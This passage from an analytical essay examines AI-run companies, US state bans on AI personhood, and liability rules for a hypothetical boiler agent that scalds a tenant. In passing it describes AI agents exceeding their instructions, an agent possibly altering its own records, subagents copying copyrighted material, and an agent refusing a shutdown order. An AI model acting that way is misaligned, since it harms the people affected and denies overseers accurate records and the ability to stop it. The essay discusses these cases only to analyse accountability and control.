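The slope that Hoel and Aguirre describe would require several things to happen together. Some AI-run companies would have to have no human who could close them or take out their money, and they would have to earn more than their competitors for long enough to become important. Courts would have to give them the speech rights of companies made up of people, and legislatures would have to leave them alone while they were still small.

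If each of these four had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they are related, because a rich company can pay for the lawyers who win speech cases and the lobbyists who delay new laws. The danger also doesn't require all four, since a single court ruling that protected political spending by memberless companies would be very hard to reverse, even if no AI ever got the vote.

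A legislature that wanted to create AI-run companies could reduce the risk by writing limits into the first statute, before the companies had property to defend or customers who depended on them. The statute would need an expiry date and a clause reserving the power to amend or repeal it, and Delaware's draft includes both. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend registration, control by natural persons, and decisions that humans can read in court. The statute would have to require an owner with the power to close the company and withdraw its money, or human control could be a formality. Officials would have to trace ownership through every intermediate company to a human, as Strine proposes for liability.

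The statute could also limit how much wealth a company accumulates. Since 1969, US tax law has required private charitable foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year, now roughly 5% of their investment assets. Under a similar rule, the company in the example that keeps everything it earns would instead grow by about 5% a year and have about $115 million after 50 years, rather than $1.2 billion. According to Legal Theory Blog, Zucca would add together the liabilities of entities under common control. Any cap on a company's size would need to add together their assets in the same way.

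These limits would have to apply to every company that an AI runs, because founders could otherwise choose an ordinary LLC.

The limit on political spending is the hardest to secure. Federal rules already bar foreign nationals from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending, so the law sometimes considers who inside a company makes the decision. A statute could similarly require a human citizen to make these decisions for an AI-run company. The Supreme Court might strike down that requirement, but the legislature could prepare by including a clause that ends the legal status letting AI-run companies operate if a court removes the limit. Courts usually, but not always, enforce such clauses.

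## Can people be held to account without making AI a person?

To avoid the risks of AI personhood, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to forbid it, and four of the bills have become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). A ban prevents an AI from being sued, but anyone the AI injures still needs a person or company that has to pay. Several existing and proposed rules would provide one without giving the AI any rights.

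### The four state bans

Idaho was the first state to ban legal personhood for AI. Liebman recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The governor signed the ban on 31 March 2022, according to BillTrack50, and it took effect that July. Under the code section reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", nor shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements".

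North Dakota's governor signed a similar law in April 2023, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361*. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changed the general definition of "person" in state law so that it "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The original bill would have denied personhood to corporations as well. Liebman points out that the final version does not forbid granting personhood. A later statute could give AI systems a legal status by defining "person" differently for its own purposes.

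Utah's ban, in force since 1 May 2024, is broader. Courts, agencies and lawmakers "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI (Utah Legislature, 2024). The law defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of companies as well as individuals, so Utah's courts could not give an AI even a company's status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

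Tennessee's law dates from 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. According to the official summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware "or any type of machine". The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office.

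Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill seems to have gone no further. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law about AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June. A sponsor would have to reintroduce any bill that did not pass before its legislative session ended.

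In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Kentucky's legislature does not meet again until January 2027.

Some newer bills also cover consciousness. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law, and a forum post, *Ohio House Bill 469*, quotes nearly identical words from Ohio's bill. Whether AI is sentient is a scientific question that legislation cannot settle. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. However, a court can apply a rule about who pays for an injury without knowing whether the AI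 felt anything.

### What does a ban change?

In the short term, a ban on AI personhood changes almost nothing, because AI systems have no legal rights or duties to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the ban's main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. That could matter one day, since judges gave American companies most of their constitutional rights.

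The four laws do not stop an AI from running a company, since only the company has to be a legal person. Liebman notes that the scholar Linda Halsey has urged Idaho to repeal its ban because it fits badly with companies that operate through AI. Utah Legislature's *Utah Code § 48-5-104* (2023) covers organisations that run partly on software. It makes a qualifying decentralised autonomous organisation a legal entity that is separate from its members and has "perpetual duration".

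Excluding AI from the legal definition of "person" might have only a small effect on company law. The model statute for LLCs defines a manager as a "person", so an AI could not hold that title. But a company could give the title to a human who had promised to do whatever the software decided. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further and bar AI systems from corporate office, according to AI Frontiers, but a company could get around that rule in the same way.

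A ban on AI personhood, like Utah's, prevents a company from arguing that its chatbot is a separate legal entity. Air Canada tried that argument in Canada and lost, although Canada had no such ban. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". However, a company subject to a ban could still argue that none of its staff did anything wrong.

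None of the four laws makes anyone liable for what an AI does. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that such a ban therefore does nothing to make companies more accountable, which seems right. The paper also suggests that a ban might discourage later legislators from working out who should pay, but they could just as easily treat it as a first step.

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question of AI personhood "permanently" because none has an expiry date. That is an exaggeration, since a later legislature can repeal them. Its proposed ten-year limit would at least force legislators to reassess what AI systems can do, but a deadlocked legislature might let a ban lapse without deciding to end it.

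### An accident that nobody predicted

People already sue the companies behind AI. Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that the families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada sued OpenAI over the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. Cases are difficult when several companies helped build the AI and none of them expected what it did.

Suppose Alder builds a general-purpose AI agent. Birch, a start-up, adapts it to control boilers, and Cedar Homes, a landlord, installs it in a block of flats. The agent finds a way of saving gas that nobody had seen in testing, and overheats the hot water as a result. Nina, a tenant, suffers burns that a court values at $600,000. Alder is rich, but Birch has only $50,000 and Cedar $200,000.

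The usual claim would be negligence. Nina would have to show that at least one of the firms failed to take reasonable care, that this caused her burns, and that the firm could have foreseen this kind of harm. The firms would reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. One of the cases it cites is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was severely burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but the boy won because burns were an obvious danger of an unattended lamp, as they are of a boiler.

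*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, arguing that companies have published so many incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions that anyone who deploys one should expect some unpredictable behaviour. On this view, unpredictability is part of the risk of deploying an agent, so it is no excuse. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may show how far judges will accept this argument. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and it covers several incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in.

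Nina would still have to prove that someone was careless. If a cheap valve would have kept the water at a safe temperature, she would have a good case against whoever should have fitted it. But if all three firms took every precaution that seemed reasonable at the time, she would lose, even if the burns were foreseeable.

### Can a company blame the AI's autonomy?

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed somebody cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That includes Alder, Birch and Cedar.

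California's law would help Nina if one of the firms had been careless. Suppose Birch forgot to set a maximum temperature. Without the law, Birch might argue that the agent's decision, not the missing limit, caused the burns. The law rules out that argument, which is what Oklahoma's sponsor wanted, but it doesn't decide whether an AI could ever be a person.

But a defendant can still raise other defences, for example that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Nina must still prove her claim, so if all three firms were careful, she gets nothing from a negligence suit in California either.

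Kentucky's proposal would apply a similar idea to criminal law. A person could not avoid criminal responsibility just because they used AI to commit the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). This is most useful against someone who tells an agent to steal. It would not solve the problem LoPucki raised, where an owner only told a program to make money and never intended the crime it committed.

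### Looking for human fault in the agent's behaviour

Sometimes a human is at fault but the victim cannot prove it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner cannot sue the software. The user gave a harmless instruction and did not know about the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses, a defence that once protected the makers of video recorders.

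Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use three features of how an AI worked as evidence about the people behind it. The AI's goals help show what those people intended, its predictions help show what they could have foreseen, and its safety features help show how much care they took. The court would then draw a diagram of how each firm, user and AI contributed to the harm, and use it to divide the blame. The AI would have no rights, duties or money of its own.

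In Nina's case, the records might show that Birch had rewarded the agent only for saving gas. They might also show that the agent had predicted dangerously hot water an hour before it reached her tap, and that Birch had given it no way to warn anyone. These facts would make Birch look careless. Without the records, Nina would know only that the water was too hot.

Foresight is the weakest part of the case. No one at Birch knew of the software's prediction, so it would be unfair to treat it as Birch's own knowledge, although a court could reasonably ask why Birch had not arranged to see such predictions. Nina would also have to get the records and trust that the agent had not altered them.

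This kind of evidence can also clear a company. If the agent had sensible goals and good safeguards, and never predicted any danger, the records would support all three firms. Operational Agency makes hidden carelessness easier to prove, but Nina would still go unpaid if no firm had been careless.

### Duties without rights

An employer must normally pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human caretaker had overheated the water to save gas, Nina could have sued Cedar without having to show that its managers were at fault. This rule applies only if the employee broke a legal duty, and an AI has no legal duties.

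Courts already attribute some of an AI's acts to the company that uses it, as the Air Canada case shows. A supplier can also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The applicant claimed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. But attributing the boiler's settings to Cedar would not by itself show that Cedar was careless.

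Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Law-Following AI* that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They worry mainly about agents that obey illegal orders. A government that wants to spy on its opponents currently needs willing officials, and some may refuse. An AI agent might never refuse unless its developers designed it to. O'Keefe and his colleagues therefore want agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to follow important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for tell them not to.

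The same idea could help Nina. If the agent owed tenants a duty of reasonable care, a court could find that the agent broke that duty and make Cedar pay, as the court would if the caretaker were human. Nina would only have to prove that the agent was working for Cedar and that a careful person would not have let the water get so hot. She would win even if every human involved had been careful, although Cedar could pay her only $200,000.

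A duty to obey the law could also make an AI harder to control. An agent that misunderstood the law might refuse a legal order, which would be dangerous if the order was to shut down. The agent would need to raise its objection while still letting people switch it off or retrain it.

Some bans on AI personhood might rule this out, because that one duty would make the agent a person under the traditional definition of a legal person. Utah's ban refers to "rights and obligations", so a court might decide that a duty alone does not count as personhood. Wisconsin's bill would have barred AI systems from holding any legal responsibilities. A legislature could avoid the problem by putting the duty on Cedar, with a law that requires a deployer to pay whenever its agent does something that would be careless if a human did it. Nina would get the same money, and nobody would need to argue about whether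 the agent was a person.

### Defective products

Product liability does not depend on anyone being careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. If the accident happened in the EU, Nina would have to prove that the boiler system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her burns.

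The directive makes this easier for Nina. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect was likely.

Birch would be the most obvious defendant, since it made the boiler system. Alder would be liable too if its agent was itself defective, and Nina could then collect the whole amount from Alder. If the fault lay only in Birch's changes, she might get no more than Birch's $50,000. Cedar would not be liable under the directive, because it only used the product.

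The firms could not avoid liability just because the agent learned this behaviour after Cedar installed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer should also remain liable for a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour.

But there is an exception for defects that nobody could have discovered. Alder and Birch would have to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the problem, not just that their own engineers missed it. They would probably fail if a university laboratory had already published a paper on agents that overheat boilers to save gas, but if nobody had seen anything like it, Nina might get nothing. The directive lets countries abolish this exception, and Finland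 and Luxembourg never adopted it under the previous directive.

The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. If an AI agent broke into a company's database, the company would usually need another legal basis for its claim. The directive also exempts free, open-source software if the developer supplied it outside any commercial activity.

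American law is less settled. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an influential summary of US product law deals mainly with "tangible personal property", a term that fits AI agents awkwardly. Some judges have been flexible, though. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

A legislature could avoid arguments about defects by making somebody liable for any harm the agent causes. The law already does this for some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Nina would then have to prove only that the agent caused her burns.

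The legislature would have to choose who pays. Cedar is the easiest firm for Nina to identify, and it decided to use the agent. But Cedar can't retrain the agent, and it has only a third of the money needed. Alder could pay in full and knows the most about the underlying system, but it may not have known about Cedar's boilers.

Making each of the three firms liable for the full amount would protect Nina best, because she could collect the whole $600,000 from Alder. Suppose a court then divided the bill equally, so that each firm owed $200,000. Birch could pay only $50,000, so Alder would cover the missing $150,000 and pay $350,000 in total. That may seem harsh on Alder if Birch was the one that took a risk. But it would give Alder a good reason to check what start-ups do with its agent and to refuse those without insurance. A developer that lets anyone download its model could not make those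 checks.

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. To address this, it proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each registered agent would carry a set of rules that software can read, and the system would check the agent's actions against those rules as they happen. The person or company responsible for the agent could withdraw its legal authority to act, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

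A rule against heating tap water above 50°C might have saved Nina, whatever the agent's reasoning, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand. The system would therefore work better against known dangers than against the surprises that make liability difficult. The proposal lists agents outside the system as one of its limits and practical testing as one of its open questions. The system could prevent some accidents and produce better records of others, but it would not replace a rule about who pays.

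Ordinary liability insurance does not settle that either, because the insurer pays only what the customer legally owes. If Cedar isn't liable, its insurer owes Nina nothing. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, by contrast, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar law for boiler agents, Nina would not have to work out whether Alder, Birch or Cedar was to blame.

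### Who would pay Nina?

The table shows how much Nina would collect if all three firms had taken reasonable care and had only the insurance the law requires. The amounts exclude legal costs.

| Rule | What Nina must prove | Who owes her money | What she collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on AI personhood, with ordinary negligence law | A firm was careless | Nobody | Nothing |
| Negligence, with no autonomy defence and the agent's records as evidence | A firm was careless | Nobody | Nothing |
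| Deployer pays if the agent's conduct would be careless in a human | A careful person would have acted differently | Cedar | $200,000 |
| EU product liability | A defect caused the burns | Birch, and Alder if its agent was defective | $600,000 if Alder is liable, $50,000 if only Birch is, and nothing if nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The agent caused the burns | Cedar | $200,000 |
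| Strict liability for all three firms | The agent caused the burns | All three | $600,000 |
| Compulsory insurance that pays victims first, with at least $600,000 of cover | The agent caused the burns | Cedar's insurer | $600,000 |

Under the last two rules, Nina would be paid in full without the agent becoming a legal person. She would still have to prove that this agent caused her burns. That is simple with one boiler, but it could be very hard if Cedar's agent had been reacting to false information from an energy company's agent, which had relied on a third agent. Strict liability would also achieve little if the only firm she could identify had no money.

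Road accidents raise a similar problem when a driver has no insurance or flees the scene. In Britain, motor insurers finance a body that compensates the victims, and drivers pay for it through their premiums. A levy on companies that sell or deploy AI agents could finance a similar fund. Victims could claim from it when they could not identify the agent or its owner. Firms that caused the harm would have to repay the fund whenever investigators found them, so that more careful companies would not have to pay for it.
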